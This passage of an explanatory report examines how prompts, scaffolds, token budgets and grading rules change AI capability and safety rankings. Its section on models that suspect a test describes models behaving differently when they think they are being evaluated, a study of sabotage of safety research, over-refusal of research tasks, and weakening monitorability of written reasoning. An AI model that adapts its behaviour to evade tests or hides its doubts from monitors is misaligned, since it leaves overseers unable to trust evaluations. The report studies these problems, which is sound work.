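| MMLU (multiple choice) | 7.7 points | 0.98 | 1.6 points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 3.4 points | 0.93 | 2.7 points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (clinical questions, out of 50) | 1.3 points | 0.89 | 0.5 points | 0.87 |

The average loss in score is a poor guide to how much a ranking will change. Replacing words with synonyms on MMLU caused the largest loss, lowering almost every model's score, but 99% of model pairs kept their order. Grammatical changes caused smaller losses on SQuAD and AMEGA, yet they reversed the order of about 6% of pairs and moved GPT-OSS-120b from 14th place to 9th on SQuAD. Most models' scores on those two tests are close together, so small differences in how much they lose can reorder them.

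Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. When words were replaced with synonyms, larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but less on SQuAD and AMEGA. A floor effect probably explains some of the MMLU result. The two weakest models scored 13% and 26% on a test where guessing among four options would score about 25%, so their scores had almost no room to fall. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that on MMLU, larger models within the same series are less sensitive to the prompt. It also finds that adding a single worked example to the prompt reduces sensitivity substantially, whereas Kostić and colleagues gave their models no examples.

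### Rewordings that change the question

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from faulty rewordings. Kostić and colleagues show a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow in which synonym substitution changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A model that has learned the theory by name could reasonably get the reworded question wrong, so at least part of the 7.7-point loss may come from faulty questions.

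Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, propose a low-effort way to find such errors, which is to run several models and flag any rewording that most of them fail even though they pass the original. In MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, they found four incorrect rewordings this way among 129 groups of problems. Removing the four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, behind Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Removing so few items can reorder only models whose scores are within about three points of each other, but anyone who trusted the benchmark would have mistaken errors in the questions for a difference between the models.

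Thomas and Thomas found the same problem in their own data. GPT-4o had written the rewordings. They audited 15 from one category, which included changes like replacing "if and only if" with "exactly when", and found seven were wrong. The method needs a human check as well, because a correct rewording might also be too hard for most models.

A model's answer can change even when a theorem is reworded correctly. To control for ability, Thomas and Thomas took 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in their original form. Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged at least one rewording of 42% of these theorems, compared with 5% for DeepSeek V3. However, every theorem in the set is true, so a model that tends to answer "true" would look consistent because of that tendency alone.

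The models also had different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the rewordings that swapped the two sides of a comparison, such as 0 ≤ √x instead of √x ≥ 0, while GPT-4o failed none of them. When the rewording replaced a term such as "prime" with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% and Claude 6–8%. A benchmark would therefore favour GPT-4o if it used only the first kind of rewording and Claude if it used only the second.

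### Token budgets

A shared token budget can favour one model even if the prompt and scaffold suit both. In March 2026, AISI reported that success rates on its hacking tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, but enough to demonstrate the trend. If each doubling added three points, measuring a gain of 15 points would take five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens.

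Unequal gains from larger token budgets can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an older model solves 45% of tasks with a million tokens and gains one percentage point each time the budget doubles, while a newer model solves 40% and gains four points per doubling. At four million tokens, the newer model leads 48% to 47%.

AISI's later study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, suggests that such differences are real. AISI ran models with large token budgets on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare. The Decoder reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The gains were largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a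 medical benchmark, every model plateaued within the standard budget. METR's 32-million-token check shows that extra tokens don't always help on software tasks either.

AISI also compared token use with the time that human experts need, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own. According to The Decoder's summary, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. A cap of ten million tokens would therefore hardly affect the short tasks but would stop agents from finishing most of the week-long ones. If newer models improve mainly on long tasks, an evaluator who keeps the same cap from year to year will understate their progress.

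### What published evaluations leave out

Published papers often test models weaker than the best available at the time. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* examines 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It compares the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing by about four points a year. But most papers don't give test dates, so many of the dates used are estimates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

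These figures measure which models researchers chose, not how well they elicited them. *Frontier Lag* also roughly estimates how the effects of weak settings might combine. It multiplies together the fraction of performance that remains after each weakening, such as using no tools or a poor scaffold, and gets about 12% of the best performance. The paper presents this as an illustration and warns that the effects aren't independent. It also acknowledges that four of the fractions reflect a change of model as well as a change of setting. The fraction for scaffolds, for instance, also involves a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

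The audit's evidence on reporting is more direct. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers about reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off. A reader comparing two reasoning models' scores from different papers will therefore usually not know whether both models were reasoning.

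## Do alignment and safety scores hold up when the prompt or scaffold changes?

On a capability test, an evaluator can look for the scaffold that produces the model's best performance. A tendency such as deception has no best performance to look for, so when the prompt or scaffold changes an alignment score, the evaluator needs another way to decide which score to use.

### Why a tendency has no best score

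Without a best score to aim for, an evaluator has two main options. One is to estimate how the model typically behaves in deployment:

typical rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r is the rate of bad behaviour in each setting and w is that setting's share of use. The other option is to search for the setting that brings out the worst behaviour and report the rate there.

Models can rank differently on typical and worst-case behavior. Suppose model A deceives users in 1% of conversations with ordinary system prompts (instructions given before a conversation) but in 20% when the prompt tells it to meet a sales target at any cost. Model B deceives users in 2% of conversations with either prompt. If one conversation in a hundred uses the sales prompt, A's typical rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 1.2%, which is lower than B's 2%. In the worst case, the sales prompt, A deceives users ten times as often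 as B.

Typical behaviour is hard to estimate because the same model can be used in very different products. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical tools built on identical models. One passes the user's question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If someone asks about a drug interaction, the first tool answers at once and the second asks for the missing information, a difference that testing the model alone can't reveal.

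The worst behaviour an evaluator finds depends on how hard they look. Suppose two identical models each have a 0.2% chance of showing some bad behaviour on any new prompt. An evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts on the first model has an 86% chance of seeing the behaviour, but one who tries 100 prompts on the second has only an 18% chance. A fair comparison of worst cases therefore requires a similar search effort for each model.

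### Six models in four settings

Most published safety scores come from putting a fixed set of questions to a model with no scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether these scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold.

The study used the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance, put 2,617 questions from four benchmarks to the models in four settings, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The settings were:

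- **Direct:** the model gets the question and answers it.
- **ReAct:** the usual simple loop, here with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model checks the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately, and combines the results.

The table gives the share of safe answers in the direct setting, then the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

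| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Not relying on a social stereotype | 90.8% | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding a common misconception | 83.5% | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones | 74.5% | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply adopting the user's opinion | 33.8% | 0 | +2 | 0 |

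Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in the direct setting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided beforehand to treat differences of less than two percentage points as negligible. ReAct and the critic both met that standard, but the critic did so only because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ. Of the 12 changes on individual benchmarks, only four were demonstrably that small.

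Much of the map-reduce loss occurs because the scaffold removes part of the test. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model often left out the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. In the 150 map-reduce runs Gringras traced, options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in no more than five of the first, second or third sub-questions. The model still received the whole question in the final step, but it had to choose an option using answers written without the options.

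Gringras then added the options to every sub-question and retested five models on 200 questions. Opus gave 189 safe answers in the direct setting, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the models, but none for Llama 4. People who use a deployed system rarely supply lettered options, so the recovered part of the loss is weak evidence of how safely the models would behave in ordinary use.

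### Opposite changes on the same questions

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it changed individual models' scores a lot. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini because Gringras excluded its sycophancy answers, which came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
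| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrinks from 38.0 points to 2.4, a model-by-setting interaction of 35.6 points. Opus also drops from first place to third. An evaluator who saw only the average change of 0.4 points would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

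One possible explanation is that the models wrote different sub-questions. Each item describes a user, often including the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus included these details in its sub-questions on 50% of items, and Llama 4 did so on 26%. Opus resisted the user's opinion 46% of the time when it left the details out, compared with 19% when it included them. Llama 4 may have improved because its sub-questions often left out the opinion it would otherwise have agreed with. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items on which models repeated the user's views may have been the ones where they were most likely to agree anyway.

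Scores also depend on how unreadable answers are counted. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if the software couldn't extract a choice from it, which happened with 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce. Excluding these answers reduces Opus's loss across the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

Gringras also used Opus to build much of the testing software, so the software might suit Opus better than the other models. The main map-reduce result doesn't depend on Opus, since the average loss without it is still 5.6 points, but the comparisons between Opus and other models need independent replication.

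### The same questions without answer options

To study answer format separately, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, without splitting up the questions. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers on four of the tests.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (70 questions) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA (30 questions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
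| BBQ (60 questions) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (50 questions) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Removing the answer options changed these scores by about 5 to 20 points. The three safety scores rose, while the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell. Recognising a correct answer is usually easier than recalling it, which may explain the fall on MMLU. On the sycophancy questions, one option agrees with the user, and its presence may make the model more likely to agree too.

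The format also changed which model looked less sycophantic. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57.1% of the time and Opus 42.1%. On the open-ended version, the rates were 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for Opus, so a 15-point lead for GPT-5.2 became a 15-point lead for Opus. If the four results are independent, this 30-point swing has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

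The ranking of GPT-5.2 and Opus changes with the sample of questions as well as with the format. GPT-5.2 had the multiple-choice lead here, but Opus was ahead by 6.5 points on the main study's 500 sycophancy questions, which were also multiple choice.

Software also graded the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps in the table combine any change in the models' behaviour with any difference between the graders. A lenient judge could have produced some of the gains on the safety tests. An AI audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient grades, but Gringras acknowledges that blind regrading by people would be a stronger check. For leniency to explain why Opus gained 33 points on sycophancy and GPT-5.2 only 3, the judge would have to favour the way Opus writes.

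Grading rules can favour one model even when the format stays the same. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers and may mention several options on the way. In one experiment, its accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the grading software took the last answer in each response instead of the first. The change made little difference to the other models' accuracy.

Gringras compared the AI judge's scoring of refusals with a simpler keyword search. Using keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One result for DeepSeek changed from a 14-point fall to a 4-point rise.

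All of these benchmarks test fairly mild problems. Gringras did not test whether answer format affects evaluations of scheming or dangerous knowledge, which could be more or less sensitive to it than these benchmarks are.

### How reliable is an average safety score?

Developers and regulators might want to combine several safety benchmarks into one number. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book about behavioural measurement, provides a way to check whether such a number would rank models the same way under other conditions. It splits the variation in scores into parts:

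score = overall average + model + scaffold + benchmark + model × scaffold + model × benchmark + scaffold × benchmark + remainder.

The model term is a model's lasting advantage, averaged over the scaffolds and benchmarks one might have used. The scaffold and benchmark terms raise or lower every model equally, as does the interaction between them, so they can't change the ranking. The two interactions that involve the model can. With four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the reliability of the average is

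G = V / (V + S/4 + B/4 + R/16).

V is the variance of the models' lasting advantages, S of the model-by-scaffold interaction, B of the model-by-benchmark interaction, and R of the remainder. This extends the formula for ranking models across several scaffolds, given in the discussion of capability tests, by adding a second source of interaction.

Gringras separately calculated how much of the variation in individual answers each factor explains. The benchmark explains 15.1%, mostly because models pass far more BBQ items than sycophancy items, a difference that doesn't help compare models. The scaffold explains 0.5%, but this measures only its average effect, in which opposite changes cancel. The share can therefore be small even when individual scores change a lot. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst settings.

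The useful figures for comparing models are 1.5% for the model, 1.9% for the model-by-benchmark interaction and 0.5% for the model-by-scaffold interaction. Models differ more in which benchmarks they do well on than in their overall safety.

Gringras estimates G at 0.251 for the average safety score. The estimated variance V gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points between models. Given G, the error in a model's average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The choice of benchmarks and scaffolds therefore affects the average more than lasting differences between models. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51.

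The calculation uses only five models, so the 95% confidence interval for G is wide, running from 0.000 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). The estimate also changes with the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Nobody has shown that the average is reliable, which is a good reason not to base a model release decision on it, although this result doesn't show that it is unreliable either.

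A low G wouldn't mean that the individual scores were inaccurate either. If all five models were equally safe, V would be zero and so would G, however precisely the tests measured each model. A specific comparison can also be clear even if the average is not. For example, Opus's 38-point lead over Llama 4 on sycophancy in the direct setting has a standard error of less than three points.

### Changing only the instructions

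Changing only a scaffold's instructions can change a safety score. In another experiment, Gringras gave six models 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls. The chains differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than four points compared with a direct call. The strongest lowered accuracy in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

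BBQ is a bias benchmark in which a passage clearly answers some questions and leaves others open. With the strongest instructions to avoid bias, the models became too cautious, and the share of "unknown" responses to questions that the passage did answer rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The instructions therefore lowered the models' scores on the benchmark.

Refusal has a similar problem, since a model can refuse too many harmless requests or too few dangerous ones, and a single score can hide which error changed. Map-reduce lowered GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, an improvement, but it also lowered Llama 4's refusals of dangerous requests from 94.4% to 83.2%.

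Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how system prompts affect three behaviours that help users: asking for missing information, letting the user steer the work, and helping the user check the answer. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders who didn't know which prompt was in use scored each behaviour from 0 to 2.

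The table gives the average score for helping the user check the answer, on the 12 requests that left out important details.

| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, and Claude scored highest with the other prompt. Claude's gain is far too large to be chance, but Llama's differences across the four prompts are not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

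Oddly, GPT-4o averaged exactly 0.33 under all four prompts, even though one explicitly asked for help with checking. Yet Vishwarupe and colleagues include an example from outside the blinded test in which GPT-4o responds to this kind of prompt by stating its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify the answer. It would be worth confirming that the prompts reached GPT-4o properly before concluding that it ignores them.

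Smaller changes in wording have less predictable effects. A five-day experiment in 2026 tested 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, using 26 prompt variations that ranged from typing errors to changes of tone. Most variations had no consistent effect across models or tests, and larger changes in wording didn't reliably have larger effects. More capable models didn't consistently have more stable scores.

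One exception was presenting a situation as hypothetical, which consistently increased sycophancy. Weaker models' scores changed more, though a few old Llama models account for much of that trend. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence for this was weaker on the honesty and persuasion tests. The experiment used only two or three original prompts per test, so it can show that wording sometimes matters, but not how much it matters in general.

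### Models that suspect a test

Two models given identical prompts can still be tested under different conditions if one of them suspects that the situation isn't real, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the situations they believe are real, and never when they suspect a test. If the first suspects a test in 10% of an evaluation's conversations and the second in 60%, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 9% and 4%. The second model would look safer, even though both would misbehave at the same rate in deployment if they believed every situation there was real.

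If one model suspects a test more often than another, the two can have the same tendency but different chances of giving the same response, which violates measurement invariance. An evaluator can't simply correct the scores by dividing by the share of conversations in which the model voiced no suspicion, because models may be most suspicious in the scenarios that offer the greatest temptation, and they may suspect a test without writing it down.

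In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research when placed in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. They also counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

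GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but its zero isn't comparable with the other models' figures. AISI could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, and GPT-5 writes little visible text when it uses tools. The count of voiced suspicions therefore depends on how much of a model's thinking the evaluator can see. Voicing a suspicion also doesn't always mean acting on it, since the other models often mentioned a possible test and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

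Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from the environment, such as implausible tool output, from suspicion that comes from the task. To make the environment more realistic, they built a scaffold that imitates Anthropic's Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks, the three Claude models could barely tell its transcripts from records of real use. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

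The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. A more realistic environment can't remove this kind of clue. But the clue may not invalidate the test, because a model given the same task in deployment might be just as likely to classify it as a test.

The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. This doesn't show that the models are equally inclined to sabotage, because some had fewer chances to do it after refusing tasks. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seldom did.

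The test also adapted to each model. Another AI model played the user and the computer environment, and it could return to an earlier point in the conversation if the tested model refused or voiced suspicion. A model that refused often could therefore go through more attempts. To account for this, Souly and colleagues separately report whether a behaviour occurred in the final attempt, whether it occurred in any attempt, and its average rate across all attempts.

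Changing the instructions to the AI model running the test affected the tested models differently. Removing the instruction to look for misalignment made the early Opus 4.5 refuse general research tasks slightly more often and Sonnet 4.5 refuse them less often.

GPT-5 also had to work in an imitation of another company's product. Developers face the same difficulty when they test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A company knows how its own models respond to its prompts and tools, but may not be able to read the reasoning of a competitor's model. If a competitor's model behaves worse in such a test, the cause could be the model's own tendencies or the unfamiliar setting.

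The models in AISI's study are now old, and suspicion appears to be increasing. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). It may also be getting harder to check what a model believed during a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, which is also where evaluators look for suspicion. If that reasoning becomes less informative in some models than in others, a model that rarely voices suspicion could have believed the scenario or could simply have left its doubts unwritten.

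## Should models be compared on the same prompt, their best prompt or equal effort?

Alignment evaluators have to choose between measuring a model's typical behaviour and its worst, because a tendency has no best score. Capability evaluators can aim for a model's best score or choose a different one, and that choice may change how the models rank. An evaluator therefore needs to decide exactly what quantity to estimate before comparing models.

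Let Y(m, k) be the score that model m would get in elicitation setting k on a test long enough to remove luck. There are four main candidates for how to compare models on this score.

| Target quantity | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Common-setting score | Y(m, k₀) | The score in one setting, k₀, that every model gets |
| Average score | Σ wₖ Y(m, k) | The average over a stated set of settings, with weights w that add up to 1 |
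| Best score within a budget | max Y(m, k), over settings that cost at most c | The highest score available to someone who can spend c on running the model |
| Equal-effort score | Y(m, k*), where k* is the setting found for m with effort e | The score after the evaluator has searched equally hard for each model |

The budget c limits the cost of running the model, while the effort e limits how hard the evaluator looks for a good setting.

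Suppose three models take a hacking test with a plain prompt, with a worked example, and with a checklist of common weaknesses to look for.

| | Plain prompt | Worked example | Checklist | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 78 | 61 | 78 |
| Model C | 66 | 58 | 62 | 62 | 66 |

The models rank C, A, B on the plain prompt, C, B, A by average score, and B, C, A by best score. Adding more test items would only confirm each of these rankings.

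The average ranking also depends on the weights. B overtakes C if the checklist's weight rises from a third to more than about 37% and the other two settings split the rest equally.

An equal-effort score depends on how the evaluator searches for a good setting. If the evaluator tries one setting at random, the expected scores are the averages, and C leads. If the evaluator tries two at random and keeps the better one, B leads, with an expected score of about 70 against 60 for A and 65 for C. But if the evaluator starts with the plain prompt and then tries the worked example, A gets 60, B 55 and C 66, which puts B last. An equal-effort comparison is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the search procedure.

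### One setting for every model

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 70 evaluations, created by AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) say they compare models on "unelicited" responses, without prompts or scaffolds tuned to each model. They chose this approach for consistency, because the best technique varies by model and there are too many techniques to try them all. They acknowledge that a shared prompt may favour some models.

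Using the same prompt for every model takes away the evaluator's discretion. If a company picks one prompt for its own model and another for a competitor's, readers have to trust that it tried equally hard for both. With a common prompt, they can rerun the comparison themselves. Some customers also need a same-prompt comparison. A company replacing the model behind an existing product without rewriting its prompts should compare the candidates on those prompts.

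Statistical precision is a weaker reason for using a common prompt. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing two models question by question, because differences in question difficulty then largely cancel out. Suppose two models score 60% and 55% on 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points if the evaluator treats the results as independent, but about 1.6 points if the models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. This method requires both models to answer the same questions, but each can have its own prompt.

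HELM, a benchmark project that Liang and colleagues launched in 2022, also gives every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* reports HELM's reasoning that prompts are part of how users behave and shouldn't need "model-specific incantations". Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do with it. Developers build models with different data and training methods, so it would be strange if one prompt hindered them all equally. In the invented example, B scores 28 points lower with the plain prompt than with its best setting, while C scores no lower.

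The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined model-specific settings with a standard agent setup when it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in 2026. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for sampling, context length, system prompt and reasoning effort, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. For agent tasks, it used a ReAct loop and a fixed token budget for each benchmark, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI describes this setup as its general method for agent tasks, which suggests that CAISI also applied it to the American models.

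CAISI estimates that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. The agent results behind that estimate are closer to common-setting scores than to best scores. On GAIA, Starace found that switching from ReAct to another scaffold raised one model's score by 28 points and another's by 2, so a different scaffold could widen or narrow the lead. The estimate is useful for comparing the models in a simple agent loop, but it doesn't establish how far apart they would be if engineers built the best agent they could around each one.

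Under the July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, evaluators should score all models the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompt depends on their goal. They should hold a prompt constant if they want to know whether it works better for one model. If they want to know what a model is capable of, they should find conditions that suit it, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about its capabilities.

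This is a sensible division, but applying the same scoring software to every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In Gringras's study, one rule for extracting answers lowered Llama 4's score by about 16 points and barely affected the other models. Evaluators need a common standard for what counts as correct, but may need different software to recognise correct answers from different models. The guidance also leaves agents and behavioural tendencies to other documents, so it doesn't answer the question for most tests of hacking or deception.

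### Averaging over settings

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that evaluators should begin with a theory of what capability is and derive the measurement from it. They apply this to prompt wording. In their simplest model, a score on question i is

score = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + error,

where θᵢ is the model's true performance on the question and s(xᵢ) is the gain or loss from the particular wording x. They assume that these gains and losses average zero over all the natural ways to ask the question. True performance is then the average score over those wordings.

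A benchmark with one wording per question can't separate a model's true performance from the effect of the wording. If a model passes a question 70% of the time, its true performance might be 70% with a neutral wording, or 60% with a wording that adds ten points. Adding questions doesn't necessarily help, because one author may write them all in a similar style that happens to suit some models.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using 20 rewordings of each question. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 points. The direction varied from model to model, so the original wording could distort the models' ranking as well as their scores. The biases in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were smaller, at most eight points.

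They also point out that 20 rewordings of 100 questions don't amount to 2,000 independent questions, so they estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, keeping each question's rewordings together. More rewordings make each question's average more precise, but they can't make up for having too few questions.

Their argument is convincing for wording, which users vary without much thought. But it is hard to decide which wordings count as natural and how common each one is. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution, so they substitute artificial rewordings. For the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings and was also one of the two models tested. Faulty rewordings, such as those Thomas and Thomas found, would lower the average for reasons unrelated to ability.

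Averages make less sense for scaffolds, because people choose a scaffold for a purpose instead of picking one at random. B's average of 61 includes two settings that an attacker who knew about the checklist would never use. Jo and Wilson's wider equation has terms for sampling settings and context, but an evaluator still can't average over these without knowing how often people use each one.

### The best setting for each model

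Harding and Sharadin argue on philosophical grounds for choosing the best setting for each model. In their example, Kevin can tell real Ming vases from forgeries. He might fail in a badly lit room, but he would still have the ability. A fair comparison of Kevin and a colleague should therefore give each of them good conditions, even if they need different ones.

By their definition, a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and any scaffold. A model is "trying" if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, even if it has no intentions.

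This requirement rules out prompts that do the task for the model. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for this by changing the input. A model that is adding should change its answer when the evaluator changes 23 to 24, but not when the evaluator replaces the plus sign with the word "plus".

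An evaluator would run many questions in several settings, discard answers in which the model didn't attempt the question, and look for a setting in which it reliably succeeds on the rest. Refusals then don't count as inability, as they do in ordinary capability scores. The definition also suits danger assessments, because an attacker can choose whichever prompt works.

Success rates on attempted tasks are harder to use for rankings. Suppose model A attempts all 100 tasks and solves 60, while model B refuses 40 and solves 45 of the other 60. B succeeds on 75% of its attempts and A on 60%, but B may have attempted easier tasks. Comparing them on the 60 tasks both attempted would be fairer, but it wouldn't measure B's ability on the other 40. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence for a capability is weak if a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

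The test for trying can also cause evaluators to miss real weaknesses. A model might add correctly when the prompt uses a plus sign but make a mistake when it uses the word "plus". Because that difference is irrelevant to the sum, a strict evaluator would discard both answers as non-attempts, though the better explanation may be that the model tried both times and is unreliable. Harding and Sharadin call the test coarse and say that evaluators sometimes need to examine a model's internal workings instead.

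A more practical objection to comparing models on their best prompts is that nobody can search every setting. The best score found so far is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and an evaluator who has spent months on one model and a day on another will usually get closer to the first model's true best. Limiting the compute used to run each model doesn't solve this, because a good prompt can take little compute to run but be hard to find.

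Harding and Sharadin also allow for narrower claims about what a model can do in a particular product. If users can change the prompt but not the company's content filter, the evaluator should vary only the prompt. A model behind a perfect filter would keep its general ability to write malware but lack that ability in the product. They also suggest treating a model in a very complex scaffold as a new model. On that view, testing A and B each in its best scaffold compares two systems, and the result may not hold for the bare models.

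### Does a better setting remove an obstacle or do the work?

Schools face a similar question when pupils with disabilities take exams. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) distinguishes an accommodation, which removes an obstacle without changing the skill being tested, from a modification, which changes the skill. Reading the questions aloud can be an accommodation on a mathematics test, but it is a modification on a test of whether pupils can read.

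Researchers have looked for a statistical way to tell the two apart. According to the interaction hypothesis, a legitimate accommodation should raise the scores of pupils who need it but not those of other pupils. In a 2005 review, Sireci, Scarpati and Li found that extra time often helped pupils without disabilities too, though it tended to help pupils with disabilities more. They therefore proposed a weaker version requiring only that pupils who need the accommodation gain more from it.

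In the invented hacking test, switching from the plain prompt to the checklist raises B's score by 28 points, leaves A's unchanged and lowers C's by four. The checklist therefore meets even the strict version of the hypothesis. But B may have gained because the checklist supplied knowledge that A and C already had. If the test is meant to measure whether a model knows where to look for weaknesses, the checklist is a modification, no matter how few models it helps.

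Repairing a broken file tool would be an accommodation on a test of hacking skill even if it added ten points to every model's score. A model-by-setting interaction shows that models respond differently to the change, but the evaluator still has to decide what the test should measure.

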